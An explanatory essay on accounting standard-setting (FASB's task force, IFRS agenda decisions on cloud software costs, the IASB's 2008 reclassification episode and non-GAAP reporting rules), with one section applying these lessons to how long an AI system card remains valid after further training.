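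When no rule settles an unclear case, audit firms may accept different treatments from their clients, and two companies with the same contract can report different profits. A full standard-setting project could remove the difference but might take years, so standard-setters use smaller committees to answer narrow questions faster. A committee that goes beyond the existing standard is in effect writing a new rule without the board's full procedure.

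### FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force

FASB formed its Emerging Issues Task Force in 1984 because its own procedure could be too slow for new problems. The SEC Historical Society's *Finding the Right Structure* describes how the Task Force worked up to about 2012. It had 10 to 15 members and a non-voting chair from FASB, and it took only questions it could answer within existing GAAP. It reached a consensus if no more than three members objected, and the consensus then needed FASB's ratification. The SEC sent a non-voting observer. It could also tell the Task Force's agenda committee when it saw only one acceptable answer, which left members little to decide.

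FASB has more than once changed how much freedom it gives the Emerging Issues Task Force. Lugo (2023), in *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year to Leverage Emerging Issues Task Force*, reports that the Task Force once controlled its own agenda, handled 30 to 40 issues in some years and issued decisions that took effect right after its meetings. By 2011 FASB was publishing each consensus for comment before voting on it. By 2023 the Task Force could work only on projects that FASB gave it, and some companies and auditors wanted a body as nimble as its international counterpart.

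FASB restored part of that freedom in 2024. The Task Force again sets its own agenda, accepts questions directly from outsiders and decides by majority vote. But FASB's chair, Richard Jones, said a consensus would "simply be a recommendation to the FASB", so companies still have to wait for the board to decide.

*FASB Selects 11 Professionals to Sit on Emerging Issues Task Force* (Bramwell, 2024) lists five chief accountants of audit firms among the 11 new members. The others included finance executives from companies and an analyst from the credit-rating agency Moody's. Because audit firms have clients who may prefer a particular answer, FASB has good reason to keep the final decision.

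### The IFRS Interpretations Committee

The IASB's equivalent is the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which has 14 voting members. Companies, auditors, investors, regulators and others with an interest in the standards can send it questions. The current handbook of the IFRS Foundation (2026), the IASB's parent body, sets four tests that a question must pass before the Committee will seek a new or changed rule:

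- The transaction is common, or likely to become so, and companies account for it differently, or probably will, with a material effect.
- The existing standards do not give companies an adequate basis for working out the answer.
- The Committee can resolve the question efficiently within the existing standards and the conceptual framework.
- The question is narrow enough to handle efficiently, but not so narrow that changing a standard would cost more than it is worth.

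If a question passes all four, the Committee can recommend that the IASB amend the standard, or it can write a formal Interpretation. For an Interpretation, it publishes a draft, normally allows at least 90 days for comment, and can proceed only if no more than four of its members vote against. The IASB must then ratify the Interpretation by the same supermajority it needs for a new standard, after which the Interpretation becomes part of the standards.

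If the question fails any of the tests, the Committee publishes an agenda decision explaining why no new rule is needed. Often the reason is that the standards already contain the answer, which the decision sets out. The public normally has 60 days to comment on a tentative version. IASB members must then say whether they object, and four objections stop publication.

An agenda decision cannot add or change a requirement, but a company must apply the standards as the decision explains once it has had "sufficient time" to make any change. The Committee issued an agenda decision on cloud software in 2021.

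### Who owns the settings in rented software

In 2019 the Committee decided that a customer who only has a right to use a supplier's software over the internet is buying a service and does not own a software asset. The next question was how the customer should account for the cost of configuring the software (choosing settings in the supplier's existing code) or customising it (changing or adding to that code).

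The person who submitted the question said the customer could record an intangible asset, record a prepayment for future services, or expense the whole cost immediately. The Committee's staff asked audit firms, national standard-setters and groups of securities regulators what companies did. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Initial Consideration* (2020), the staff received 14 replies, and many reported seeing all three treatments. The staff also searched published accounts and found no customer that disclosed which treatment it used. An investor comparing two such companies would therefore not have known to adjust for any difference in treatment.

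The first of two steps in the IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Configuration or Customisation Costs in a Cloud Computing Arrangement* (2021) is to decide whether the customer has an asset. A customer has one only if it can obtain the future benefits and restrict other people's access to them. The supplier controls the software, so the customer often has no asset, but it may have one if the work produces separate code that the customer controls.

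Second, a customer without an asset must record an expense when it receives the set-up service. IAS 38 has no test for whether set-up is a separate service or part of the access the customer is paying for, so the Committee borrowed one from IFRS 15, the standard suppliers use to record revenue.

Suppose a company pays $1 million to set up software that it will use for five years, and all the work takes place in the first year.

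| Facts | Expense, year 1 | Expense, each of years 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The work creates code that the customer controls and can record as an asset | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The supplier does the work, and it is not separate from access to the software | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The supplier does the work as a separate service, or another firm does it under its own contract | $1 million | $0 |

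The decision still allows different results, but they now depend on the contract and the work rather than on the company's preference. A company that had been recording an asset it did not control had to stop. Andrew King, a partner at the audit firm KPMG Australia, told the trade publication ARN that many companies had recorded these costs as assets. They had then spread the cost through amortisation, a yearly charge excluded from EBITDA, a popular measure of earnings. An immediate expense reduces EBITDA, so the decision could make a company look less profitable on that measure even though it had paid the same cash. For some companies the effect was larger than expected, according to Mullins in *The impact of IFRIC’s agenda decision on cloud computing costs*.

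### Whether agenda decisions make new rules

The Committee received 19 letters on its tentative decision, and only five agreed with its analysis. The IFRS Foundation's *Comment letters on tentative agenda decision* (2021) summarises the objections. Alberta-Pacific, a Canadian forestry company, argued that it controlled its configuration because no competitor could use it. The staff replied that a company can benefit from the configuration work without controlling the underlying software. Other respondents objected to treating these costs differently from similar costs for software that a company develops itself. Some wanted the IASB to follow FASB, which since 2018 has required companies to record certain set-up costs as assets and spread them over the contract.

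Many respondents asked for a standard-setting project. They argued that IAS 38 could not be an adequate basis for the answer if a customer had to look in a standard written for suppliers. The staff considered borrowing from another standard a normal part of standards based on principles. The IFRS Foundation's *Finalisation of agenda decision* (2021) records that 13 of the Committee's 14 members voted to confirm the decision in March 2021. The Committee suggested that the IASB consider the complaints about IAS 38 when it next planned its work, and the IASB let the decision stand.

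The critics have a stronger case against the second step than the first. The Committee's point about control follows closely from the definition in IAS 38, and even those who disliked the result did not dispute the technical analysis. But IAS 38 does not direct customers to the revenue standard. The audit firm EY pointed out that many customers did not use the revenue standard this way in practice and might lack the information to do so. The decision therefore worked much like a new rule for them.

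The dispute over the status of agenda decisions is older than this case. The IFRS Foundation used to call them "helpful, informative and persuasive", wording that suggested companies had some choice, according to the accounting magazine INTHEBLACK. IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation publishes revised Due Process Handbook* (2020) reports that the foundation revised its handbook in August 2020 to clarify their authority and added the requirement for the IASB to consider each one. David Hardidge, an Australian financial reporting expert, told INTHEBLACK that an agenda decision was now a "mini-interpretation" and mandatory by implication. He also told the Committee in a letter about the cloud case that it was "nonsensical" that the accounting could depend on who did the set-up work.

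The main weakness of the agenda-decision procedure is how little IASB members have to consider, more than the lower number of votes. Under the older handbook described in IAS Plus' *IASB due process*, a standard needed nine votes from a 15-member IASB, so seven opponents could block it. Four can block an agenda decision. Members consider whether a project is unnecessary and whether the text avoids changing any requirement, but they do not have to decide whether the resulting information is useful enough to justify the cost. An Interpretation also has a fixed starting date and a published basis for conclusions, whereas each company has to judge for itself how much time is "sufficient" to apply an agenda decision.

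Some of these complaints came up again when the IFRS Foundation next revised its handbook. A few respondents asked for starting dates or thought the threshold for standard-setting was too high. *Finalising the amendments* (IFRS Foundation, 2026) recommended against making such changes without wider consultation, because few people had suggested each one.

The Committee's defenders can reply that it answered the cloud question within about four months of publishing its first analysis, after public comment and with written reasons. A full review of IAS 38 would have left companies using all three treatments for much longer. This defends the procedure well for questions that can be answered from the standard, but the procedure's speed also gives the Committee a reason to find answers in the standard that aren't there.

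### Is a model the same after further training?

A committee that interpreted criteria for AI safety claims would soon have to decide how long a system card remains valid. Suppose a developer publishes a card for version 4.2 of its model in January. It then trains the model further four times, mainly to improve its coding ability, and each time replaces the old version without changing the name. In October, a customer asks whether the January card still describes the model on sale.

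SB 53's duty to publish risk summaries also covers a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but the Act does not define the phrase.

Under one reading, the model stays the same until the developer renames it. This takes little work and is easy for customers to follow, but developers choose the names and could avoid a new report by keeping an old one. Under a stricter reading, any change to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, creates a new model. An auditor could check this easily, but a developer that retrained its model to refuse more dangerous requests would need a full new card, which might discourage it from making the improvement. The rule would also not cover a developer that removed a filter without changing the weights.

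Under the third reading, the card remains valid as long as its claims are still materially true. This suits readers best, since they care about the danger rather than the label. It also fits the draft framework in the previous section, which lets one claim cover several versions if tests show no material difference. But the developer has to judge what is material, and small changes can add up. The invented results below show how many of 200 cyberattack tasks each version completes.

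| Version | Tasks completed | Change from previous version | Change from system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| January system card | 60 (30%) | | |
| First update | 66 (33%) | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second update | 72 (36%) | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third update | 78 (39%) | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth update | 84 (42%) | 3 points | 12 points |

If the developer compares each version only with the one before, it can call every change immaterial and never publish a new card. A ruling would therefore have to specify the comparison as well as the size of change that matters. It might read:

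> A safety claim covers only the version the developer tested. If the developer changes the weights, safeguards or tools, it may extend the claim to the new version if it repeats the main tests under the same conditions and the result is less than five percentage points worse than in the system card. Otherwise it must publish a new claim before release. The developer must number every version and publish the result of every check.

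Under this ruling, the developer would need a new claim at the second update. The five-point limit is open to argument, though. If the developer draws 200 fresh tasks for each check, an unchanged model would show a gap of at least five points in either direction over a quarter of the time. With 2,000 tasks, this would happen less than once in a thousand checks. The ruling would therefore also need to set a minimum number of tasks. Otherwise, developers would sometimes write new cards because of chance and sometimes miss a real increase in danger.

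Accountants face a similar problem when a borrower exchanges old debt for new debt with the same lender. In November 2024, FASB agreed to add a project on when certain exchanges count as ending one debt and creating another, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds November 20 Meeting* (2024). FASB treated this as a question to settle by changing the standard.

The AI ruling would probably need a similar split. If the criteria already required every claim to name the version tested, a committee could publish the first sentence as an agenda decision, because that sentence would only explain an existing rule. No existing rule would specify the five-point limit or the number of tasks, so the committee would have to set those through a formal Interpretation or an amendment. That would take months, and the developer might update its model again in the meantime. But the agenda decision alone would stop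 the developer from presenting the January results as describing the October model.

The committee would also have to adapt the test of whether a question is widespread. Thousands of companies rent software, but only a handful train frontier models, so a practice at one developer could affect a large share of the people exposed to the risk. Staff working on the cloud question could ask audit firms what their many clients did, whereas an AI committee would have to ask the developers themselves and would need the power to require answers.

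## The IASB and the 2005 switch to international standards

The cloud software decision applied wherever companies use international standards, now more than 140 jurisdictions according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The IASB has no legal power in any of them. The SEC enforces FASB's standards, but the IASB depends on many governments, each of which can reject or change its standards.

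### From a part-time committee to an independent board

Professional accounting bodies from nine countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973, the year FASB replaced the Accounting Principles Board. The international committee's members worked part-time and came from the national professions. Accounting differed widely between their countries, so many early standards allowed a choice of methods, as the American committee's bulletins had in the 1940s.

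By the 1990s more companies wanted to raise money abroad, especially in the United States. The SEC required foreign companies that did not use US GAAP to file a reconciliation, which recalculated their profit and net assets under American rules. International standards would be far more useful to companies if the SEC dropped this requirement, so the SEC's opinion of the body that wrote them mattered a great deal.

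When the committee's members negotiated its future, the SEC favoured a small board of independent experts, while European officials preferred one that represented countries. The outcome in 2001 was closer to the American model. Trustees of a new private foundation appointed a board of mostly full-time members for their technical skill. De Luca and Prather-Kinsey, in *Legitimacy Theory May Explain The Failure of Global Adoption of IFRS*, believe that the IASB based its procedure on the American one to gain acceptance around the world.

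The SEC dropped the reconciliation in 2007, but only for companies that followed the standards exactly as the IASB had issued them. The SEC said at the time that it gave significant weight to the IASB's "sustainability, governance and continued operation in a stand-alone manner" and noted the foundation's ability to obtain stable funding, as the journalist Soyoung Ho reports in *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*.

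### Adoption by national law

The European Union made the largest early commitment. A regulation of 2002 required companies listed on its stock exchanges to use international standards in their group accounts from 2005. But the EU did not hand its lawmaking to a private board in London. Each new standard or amendment has to pass through a procedure called endorsement before it binds European companies:

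1. The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), a private body of accounting experts, advises the European Commission on whether to accept the standard.
2. The Commission drafts a regulation, and a committee of member states votes on it.
3. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can object.
4. The Commission publishes the regulation, which makes the standard law in every member state.

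The tests for endorsement include relevance and comparability, which also appear in the conceptual framework. A standard must also serve the "European public good", which lets governments object to it on economic grounds. In 2004 the EU endorsed IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as shares, bonds and loans, but left out parts of it.

De Luca and Prather-Kinsey call much of the world's adoption "pseudo-adoption", because countries often change the standards or put them through their own procedure. The term is harsh for a country that adopts a standard in full a few months late. It fits better where a government rewrites a rule, because an investor who sees a reference to international standards may wrongly assume that the country's rules match them.

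A company that uses a local exception no longer follows the standards as the IASB issued them, so it may lose its exemption from reconciling its accounts to American standards. This discourages governments from making their own changes to the standards, but only if their companies want access to American investors.

### How the IASB's procedure differs from FASB's

The IASB follows most of the steps that FASB used for stock options, including public meetings, exposure drafts and published reasons. It normally allows 120 days for comments on an exposure draft, twice FASB's usual minimum for a major change. A committee of the foundation's trustees checks that the board has followed its procedure, and the board must inform that committee before voting on a final standard.

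The IASB's constitution also requires geographic balance, normally allotting four seats each to Asia–Oceania, Europe and the Americas, one to Africa and one to a member from any region. Members must vote as individuals, not as representatives of their regions. Up to three can work part-time if they meet the independence rules, whereas all FASB members are full-time.

To save money, the trustees are shrinking the board from 14 members to 10. The IFRS Foundation (2026) proposed new voting rules in August because the existing ones would let a small minority of a 10-member board block a standard.

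| Board | Votes needed for a standard | Opponents who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| FASB, seven members | 4 | 4 |
| IASB, 14 members | 9 | 6 |
| IASB, ten members, existing rule | 8 | 3 |
| IASB, ten members, proposed rule | 7 | 4 |

FASB needs only a simple majority to pass a standard. Even under the proposal, the IASB would need one vote more than that. Requiring wider agreement may make standards easier for governments to accept, but it makes them harder to pass. The trustees concede that a smaller board will probably include people from fewer jurisdictions.

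### Eight days in October 2008

During the financial crisis, the market prices of many bonds and other securities fell sharply. Under IAS 39, a bank had to report the assets in its trading portfolio at fair value and deduct any fall in value from its profit. It could not move those assets into a category that avoided the deduction. American rules allowed such a move in rare circumstances, and European leaders complained that the difference put their banks at a disadvantage.

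The change they wanted went from political demand to European law in eight days:

- On October 7, EU finance ministers asked for European companies to have the same treatment as their competitors, starting with the third quarter.
- On October 13, the IASB issued an amendment that allowed the transfers and applied from July 1.
- On October 14, EFRAG recommended endorsement. EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments* records that it, too, skipped public consultation.
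- On October 15, the Commission made the amendment law in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1004/2008* (2008).

The trustees had allowed the IASB to suspend its normal procedure, and it published no exposure draft. It wrote the amendment in about a week, according to a summary by KPMG in The Philippine Star (2008). The Commission announced that the result fully achieved the ministers' objectives, in a statement reproduced by the financial news site Mondo Visione.

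Suppose a bank's trading portfolio included bonds worth €100 million on July 1 and €80 million on September 30. The old rule required it to deduct €20 million from its third-quarter profit. The amendment let it treat the bonds as having left the trading portfolio on July 1 at €100 million. If it planned to keep them and still expected the borrowers to pay in full, it deducted nothing.

The argument for equal treatment had some force. Two banks with the same bonds should not report different profits just because one is in Frankfurt and the other in New York. The IFRS Foundation's *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* presents the amendment as reducing such a difference, and cites that quarter's market deterioration as a possible example of the rare circumstances the rule required. Someone who thought trading prices had become meaningless could reasonably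 prefer to value the bonds by their expected cash flows.

Backdating is harder to defend. In mid-October a bank already knew which of its assets had fallen since July, so it could transfer only those. An ordinary consultation would have given investors a chance to object to this before the rule took effect. The amendment did require banks to disclose the gains and losses they would otherwise have reported, so a careful reader could undo much of the effect, as readers of stock option footnotes could after 1995.

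*Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*, by the audit firm Mazars, found that 11 of 12 European banks used the amendment and avoided €13.5 billion in losses. They moved almost €111 billion of assets out of the trading category and €190 billion out of another category. A sample of 12 cannot show how common the practice was among European banks in general.

The pressure continued after the concession. The Commission soon sent the IASB a list of further topics to resolve before the end of 2008, according to Forvis Mazars' *IFRS newsletter* (2008). Liesel Knorr, president of the German standard-setter, expected more pressure in November, as banks approached their year-end accounts. The Accountant quotes the IASB's chairman, David Tweedie, as replying, "I suspect she is right."

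FASB had also given way to politicians over stock options, but only after a long consultation, and it held its position once the SEC backed it. The IASB had no regulator to back it. If it refused, the EU could write its own exception, as it had in 2004, and the IASB would lose control of the standard in its most important market. That would have hurt the EU too, because European companies might then have had to resume reconciling their accounts to American standards. But in a crisis, governments had more reason to worry about their banks than about the reconciliation.

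The episode suggests that an international standard-setter is most exposed to pressure from a government whose departure would leave it with far fewer users. Sound procedure offers limited protection, because the same government can demand that the body suspend the procedure. The foundation's later rules, as IAS Plus describes them, require 75% of the trustees to approve any comment period shorter than 30 days. This makes another rushed change harder, but the trustees could face the same pressure as the board.

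### The Monitoring Board

In 2009 the foundation added a Monitoring Board of public authorities, whose members include the SEC and the European Commission. The Monitoring Board approves trustee appointments, advises the trustees and reviews how they carry out their duties, including fundraising. It can also refer an accounting problem to the IASB through the trustees. The IASB must consider the problem but can decline to act if it explains why.

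The Monitoring Board cannot write or veto a standard or punish a company that breaks one. Its members have those powers only at home, under their own laws. De Luca and Prather-Kinsey suggest that the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of national regulators, use its place on the Monitoring Board to enforce the standards for companies listed in several countries. This would require governments to give up some control of their own markets, and De Luca and Prather-Kinsey identify governments' reluctance to do so as the main obstacle to common standards.

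The Monitoring Board has the most influence over appointments. It approved the choice of Steven Maijoor, a central banker and former head of the EU's securities regulator, to chair the trustees from January 2027, according to ESG Post's *IFRS Foundation appoints Steven Maijoor and Sam Woods to top leadership roles*. The arrangement makes a private foundation somewhat accountable to the public without letting officials vote on accounting standards. But it might not have helped in 2008, because the Commission would have sat on the body meant to protect the IASB.

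### What common standards achieved

The 2005 switch let researchers test whether common standards help investors. Many studied liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. One measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices. If those prices are €9.90 and €10.10, the spread is 20 cents, or 2%. Better accounts should narrow the spread, because the dealer runs less risk of trading with someone who knows more about the company.

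*Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) examined companies in 26 countries that had to adopt the standards. It compared changes in their liquidity with changes at companies elsewhere, to separate the effect of the standards from worldwide trends. On average, liquidity improved around the time of the switch. The study also found that companies' cost of raising capital fell and their share prices rose relative to their assets, but only when the analysis allowed for investors reacting before the official date.

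These gains appeared only in countries where legal enforcement was strong and companies had reasons to be open with investors. The researchers also found that companies that had adopted the standards voluntarily in earlier years gained again when the standards became compulsory, and gained more than companies switching for the first time. This is difficult to explain by the standards alone, because the early adopters were already using them. The early adopters may have benefited because other companies became easier to compare with them, but many governments had also tightened enforcement at about the same time.

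Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) tried to separate these causes in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*. Only some countries tightened enforcement when they switched, and companies with different financial years had to switch on different dates. The researchers could therefore compare companies that experienced the switch, tighter enforcement or both.

| What changed for the companies | What happened to liquidity |
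|---|---|
| They switched to the standards and their country substantially tightened enforcement | It improved |
| They switched, but enforcement did not change substantially | Little evidence of improvement, even in countries with strong legal systems |
| Enforcement tightened, but they did not switch at that time | It improved by a similar amount |

The improvement occurred only in five European countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, where officials had begun to review company accounts more actively. The third row is the strongest evidence against the claim that the standards themselves caused the gains.

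The result may have other explanations. It rests on only five countries, and governments that strengthened enforcement may have made other reforms at the same time, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. The companies in the third row also already had accounting standards, though different ones, so their experience shows what better enforcement can add to existing standards. It does not show that officials could have enforced good reporting without any standards, as a regulator checking AI safety claims today would have to do.

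Liquidity is also an indirect test, since a share may become easier to trade for reasons unrelated to comparability. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2012) tested comparability more directly in *Are IFRS-based and US GAAP-based Accounting Amounts Comparable?* They took companies from 27 countries that had adopted the international standards and matched them with similar American companies. They then estimated how each group's profits and net assets related to its share prices, and judged the accounts to be more comparable when this relationship was more similar across the two groups.

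In a hypothetical example, the American relationship implies a share price of $50 for a certain set of figures. The relationship for foreign companies implies $62 under their old national rules and $55 under international standards, so the gap falls from $12 to $5. The study found that the foreign companies' accounts did become more comparable with American ones after adoption, though differences remained. The improvement was greater where enforcement was strong and where adoption was compulsory.

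The method relies on share prices, which also respond to interest rates, investors' mood and the growing links between economies. FASB and the IASB were also bringing their standards closer together during these years. The comparison is with American companies, so it is weaker evidence of whether a French company became easier to compare with a German one. A direct test would be to give several companies' accountants the same transactions and see whether they reported the same profit.

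### Who pays for the IASB

The IASB has no compulsory fee like FASB's. The IFRS Foundation depends on contributions from governments, companies, audit firms and others, and also earns money from licences and publications. Ho reports that its 2024 revenue was £67.6 million, 61% of it from contributions. Part of that money supports the International Sustainability Standards Board, a sister board the foundation created in 2021.

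A country can require its companies to use the international accounting standards without helping to pay for them. The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the standards contribute funding. The rest use them for free, and a government has little reason to contribute if it expects others to fund the board. An international body for AI safety claims would face the same problem unless governments agreed to contribute when they adopted its criteria.

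After a loss in 2024, the foundation cut its staff costs by 15% and returned to surplus in 2025, with reserves of £49 million. In August 2026 its trustees approved a five-year plan to seek money from more governments and from participants in capital markets, and to charge more effectively for licences (IFRS Foundation, 2026). The IASB can draw on the foundation's reserves in the meantime. It still accepts voluntary contributions of the kind that FASB gave up.

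These finances have given the SEC new leverage. In a speech in Paris on September 10, 2025, Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, warned that the SEC might review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding". He had voted for that decision as a commissioner. He also said that the foundation's work on sustainability must not divert it from funding the IASB, and that accounting standards must not become a "backdoor" for political or social agendas. The foundation replied that its accounting and sustainability boards operate and raise money separately.

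Atkins's concern about funding was reasonable, since the SEC had named stable funding as one of its considerations in 2007. But his remedy would burden foreign companies, which do not control the foundation's budget. His speech also linked the IASB's ability to pay its staff to his objections to the subject a different board covers. A standard-setter that needs a regulator's approval may find it hard to address one complaint without giving in to the other.

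Some supporters of reconciliation have reasons unrelated to funding. Dennis Beresford, who chaired FASB during the stock option dispute, told Ho that the SEC should seriously consider restoring reconciliation because the two boards no longer treat convergence as a priority. Jack Ciesielski, a member of FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force, argued that reconciliations had provided the best evidence of how much results differed under the two sets of standards. Restoring them would give investors comparable figures, but companies would again have to prepare figures under both sets of rules.

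The SEC is separately reconsidering which companies count as foreign. In its 2026 agenda, it expected to issue a proposal in October, according to Mondaq's *Recent SEC Updates Affecting Foreign Private Issuers*. A company that lost foreign status would have to prepare its US filings under US GAAP, regardless of how well governments funded the IASB.

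## Company-defined measures and Regulation G

When foreign companies had to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP, investors could trace the difference between two official sets of rules. Since 2003 the SEC has required a similar reconciliation from any public company that publishes a profit figure it defined itself. The company must still report its results under GAAP, but it may also tell investors what it would have earned without certain costs.

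Accountants call a company-defined measure of this kind a non-GAAP measure. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) defines it as a number for a company's performance, financial position or cash flow that leaves out amounts included in the nearest GAAP figure, or includes amounts left out of that figure.

### How a loss becomes a profit

In this invented example, which ignores tax, a company closes an office and also pays its staff partly in stock options.

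| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Ordinary operating costs | −90 |
| Employee stock options | −8 |
| Cost of closing the office | −7 |
| **GAAP loss** | **−5** |
| Add back stock options | +8 |
| Add back cost of closing the office | +7 |
| **"Adjusted" profit** | **+10** |

The company can defend the second adjustment. An investor who wants to predict next year's profit may reasonably ignore the cost of closing an office, provided the company does not close another one every year. The first adjustment is weaker, because the company will probably keep granting options. FASB took almost 21 years to get that cost into reported profit, and companies can take it out again in their adjusted figures. SEC staff indicated in 2016 that they had not focused on this adjustment, according to Deloitte's *4.3 What Is a Potentially Misleading Non-GAAP Measure?*

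Another company with identical accounts might add back only the office closure and report an adjusted profit of $2 million. An investor comparing $10 million with $2 million would see a difference that comes entirely from what each company chose to add back.

### Pro forma profits before 2003

The SEC had worried about this since at least 1973, when it warned that companies' own measures were producing conflicting results and confusing investors. It argued that letting each company choose its own measure would not solve the problem, even if GAAP profit described an industry badly. *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2002), the SEC proposal that preceded the 2003 rule, reprints that warning.

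The practice spread anyway, usually under the name "pro forma" earnings. Gillis (2001), in *Corporate America's New Math*, reported that the network equipment maker Cisco had turned a quarterly GAAP loss of $2.7 billion into a profit of $230 million. Amazon published three losses for the first quarter of 2001, according to a press article in the Shareholder Forum's *NYSSA Forum Program* (2001): a "pro forma operating" loss of $49 million, a "pro forma net" loss of $76 million and a GAAP loss of $234 million. A spokesman said the pro forma numbers reflected how Amazon and Wall Street analysts thought about the business, and pointed out that Amazon had included the GAAP figures too.

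The Associated Press added up the 2001 earnings reports of Northern California's 100 largest technology companies, in an analysis printed by the Berkeley Daily Planet (2001). Together the companies lost $70.9 billion under GAAP but earned $10 billion on their own measures. A year earlier, they had earned $22.3 billion under GAAP and $27.5 billion on their own measures. Most of the new gap came from bad investments, layoffs and other special charges. Many of those charges may have been exceptional, but they were still losses to shareholders.

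In January 2002 the SEC acted against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts over a press release from October 1999. The company had announced a quarterly profit of $14.0 million, or 63 cents a share, before a one-time charge of $81.4 million for closing a casino. Analysts had expected 54 cents. The SEC's *In the Matter of Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, Inc* (2002) found that the profit also included an undisclosed one-time gain of $17.2 million, from fixtures and other property that the company took over when a restaurant's lease ended. Without the gain, the profit would have been 14 cents a share. The company's share price rose 7.8% on the day of the announcement and fell about 6% three days later, when analysts at Deutsche Banc Alex Brown reported the effect of the gain.

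The release's financial data did include the GAAP result, a loss of $67.4 million. A reader could therefore have reconciled the two figures:

−$67.4 million + $81.4 million = $14.0 million

The sum is correct, but it doesn't reveal the gain, because both figures included it. A reconciliation shows what a company took out of its GAAP result, but not what else it should have taken out. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to repeat the violation but did not fine it.

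### Two duties for every announcement and more for filings

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act directed the SEC to write rules on pro forma figures. Regulation G, which took effect in March 2003, lets companies keep publishing these figures but imposes two duties. First, a company must present the most directly comparable GAAP figure and reconcile its own figure to it, numerically if the figure covers a past period. Second, the company's figure must not be misleading when taken together with the information around it. The second duty covers cases like Trump Hotels, where the figure was arithmetically correct but misleading.

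The SEC had needed to show that Trump Hotels acted knowingly or recklessly. Under Regulation G, it can also bring a case simply because a company left out the reconciliation. Preparing one takes little work, because a company that has calculated an adjusted profit already knows what it adjusted. The SEC estimated that a junior accountant would need about half an hour each time.

Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on what companies file, goes further by requiring the company to give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence and explain why its own measure is useful to investors. The company cannot remove a cost from its measure by calling it non-recurring if a similar one arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two. It also cannot give its measure a name that investors could confuse with a GAAP term.

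The prominence rule also covers the earnings releases that companies send to the SEC, which often reach investors before the full accounts. A headline that gives adjusted profit before GAAP profit would break the rule, according to the staff guidance in Deloitte's *3.3 Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the SEC invited comments in January 2026 on reforming all of Regulation S-K, so the rule may change.

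The SEC made some concessions to the companies it regulated. It had proposed banning adjusted earnings per share from filings, but dropped the idea after objections that investors would lose useful information. It also exempted EBITDA from one of the prohibitions because so many people already used it.

### Staff guidance and the DXC case

Much of the detail comes from SEC staff, who publish answers to common questions. In 2016 they warned companies against removing one-off charges while leaving in one-off gains, the problem in the Trump Hotels case. They also objected to a company adjusting for an item this year but not for a similar one last year, unless the company discloses and explains the change.

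The staff became stricter in December 2022 and now treat an operating cost as recurring if it arises repeatedly or occasionally, even at irregular intervals. A restaurant chain that opens a few branches a year can't easily leave out the cost of opening them, because growth is part of its business. The staff also object to "individually tailored" accounting, such as counting a subscription as revenue when the company sends the bill rather than over the life of the contract.

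In another answer from 2022, the SEC staff said they believe a measure can be misleading enough that even a detailed explanation of every adjustment would not stop it from misleading readers. The SEC took a similar view in 1938, when it stopped letting companies use footnotes to excuse unsupported accounting.

A company can also follow the format but include the wrong costs. DXC Technology, an IT services company, excluded what it called transaction, separation and integration costs from its adjusted profit. The SEC (2023) found that between 2018 and early 2020 DXC had put tens of millions of dollars of other expenses into that category, materially overstating its adjusted profit in three quarters. DXC paid an $8 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC accused it of negligence, not deliberate deception, and alleged that it had no policy on non-GAAP measures, according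 to Mondaq's *SEC Charges DXC With Misleading Non-GAAP Disclosures*.

In the example above, the company could do the same by relabelling $3 million of ordinary costs as part of the office closure. Its GAAP loss would still be $5 million, but its adjusted profit would rise from $10 million to $13 million, and the reconciliation would still add up. An outsider would need to see the invoices to notice.

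### What changed after 2003

Two studies from 2008 suggest that the SEC's intervention helped, but that some companies adapted to it. *The Impact of the SEC's Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures* (Frank Heflin and Charles Hsu) found modest declines in how often companies excluded costs and how often their announced profits met analysts' forecasts.

*SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, by Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay, examines the costs that companies excluded from their adjusted figures. A truly one-off cost should be of little use in predicting later profits. After the SEC stepped in, the excluded costs were generally less predictive than before. Companies that stopped publishing adjusted figures had previously tended to exclude more dubious costs.

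But "special items", the category for restructuring and similar charges, became better predictors of later profits, which suggests that managers had moved ordinary costs into the category investors were most willing to ignore. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers inferred the shift from later results and could not see how each company classified its costs. The period also included Enron's collapse and the end of the technology boom, either of which could have changed what companies excluded.

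### IFRS 18 and audited notes

U.S. rules keep non-GAAP measures out of the financial statements and their notes, so the annual audit does not directly cover them. The IASB took a different approach in IFRS 18, which it issued in April 2024 for financial years starting on or after January 1, 2027.

IFRS 18 covers management-defined performance measures, which are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications outside its accounts to give management's view of its overall performance. "Adjusted operating profit" would usually qualify, but free cash flow and customer numbers would not. The company must put all such measures in a single note, explain how it calculates each one and why it is useful, and reconcile it to the nearest subtotal that the standards define. It must also show how each adjustment affects tax and the share of profit belonging to outside owners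 of its subsidiaries. Auditors have to check all this because the notes are part of the accounts.

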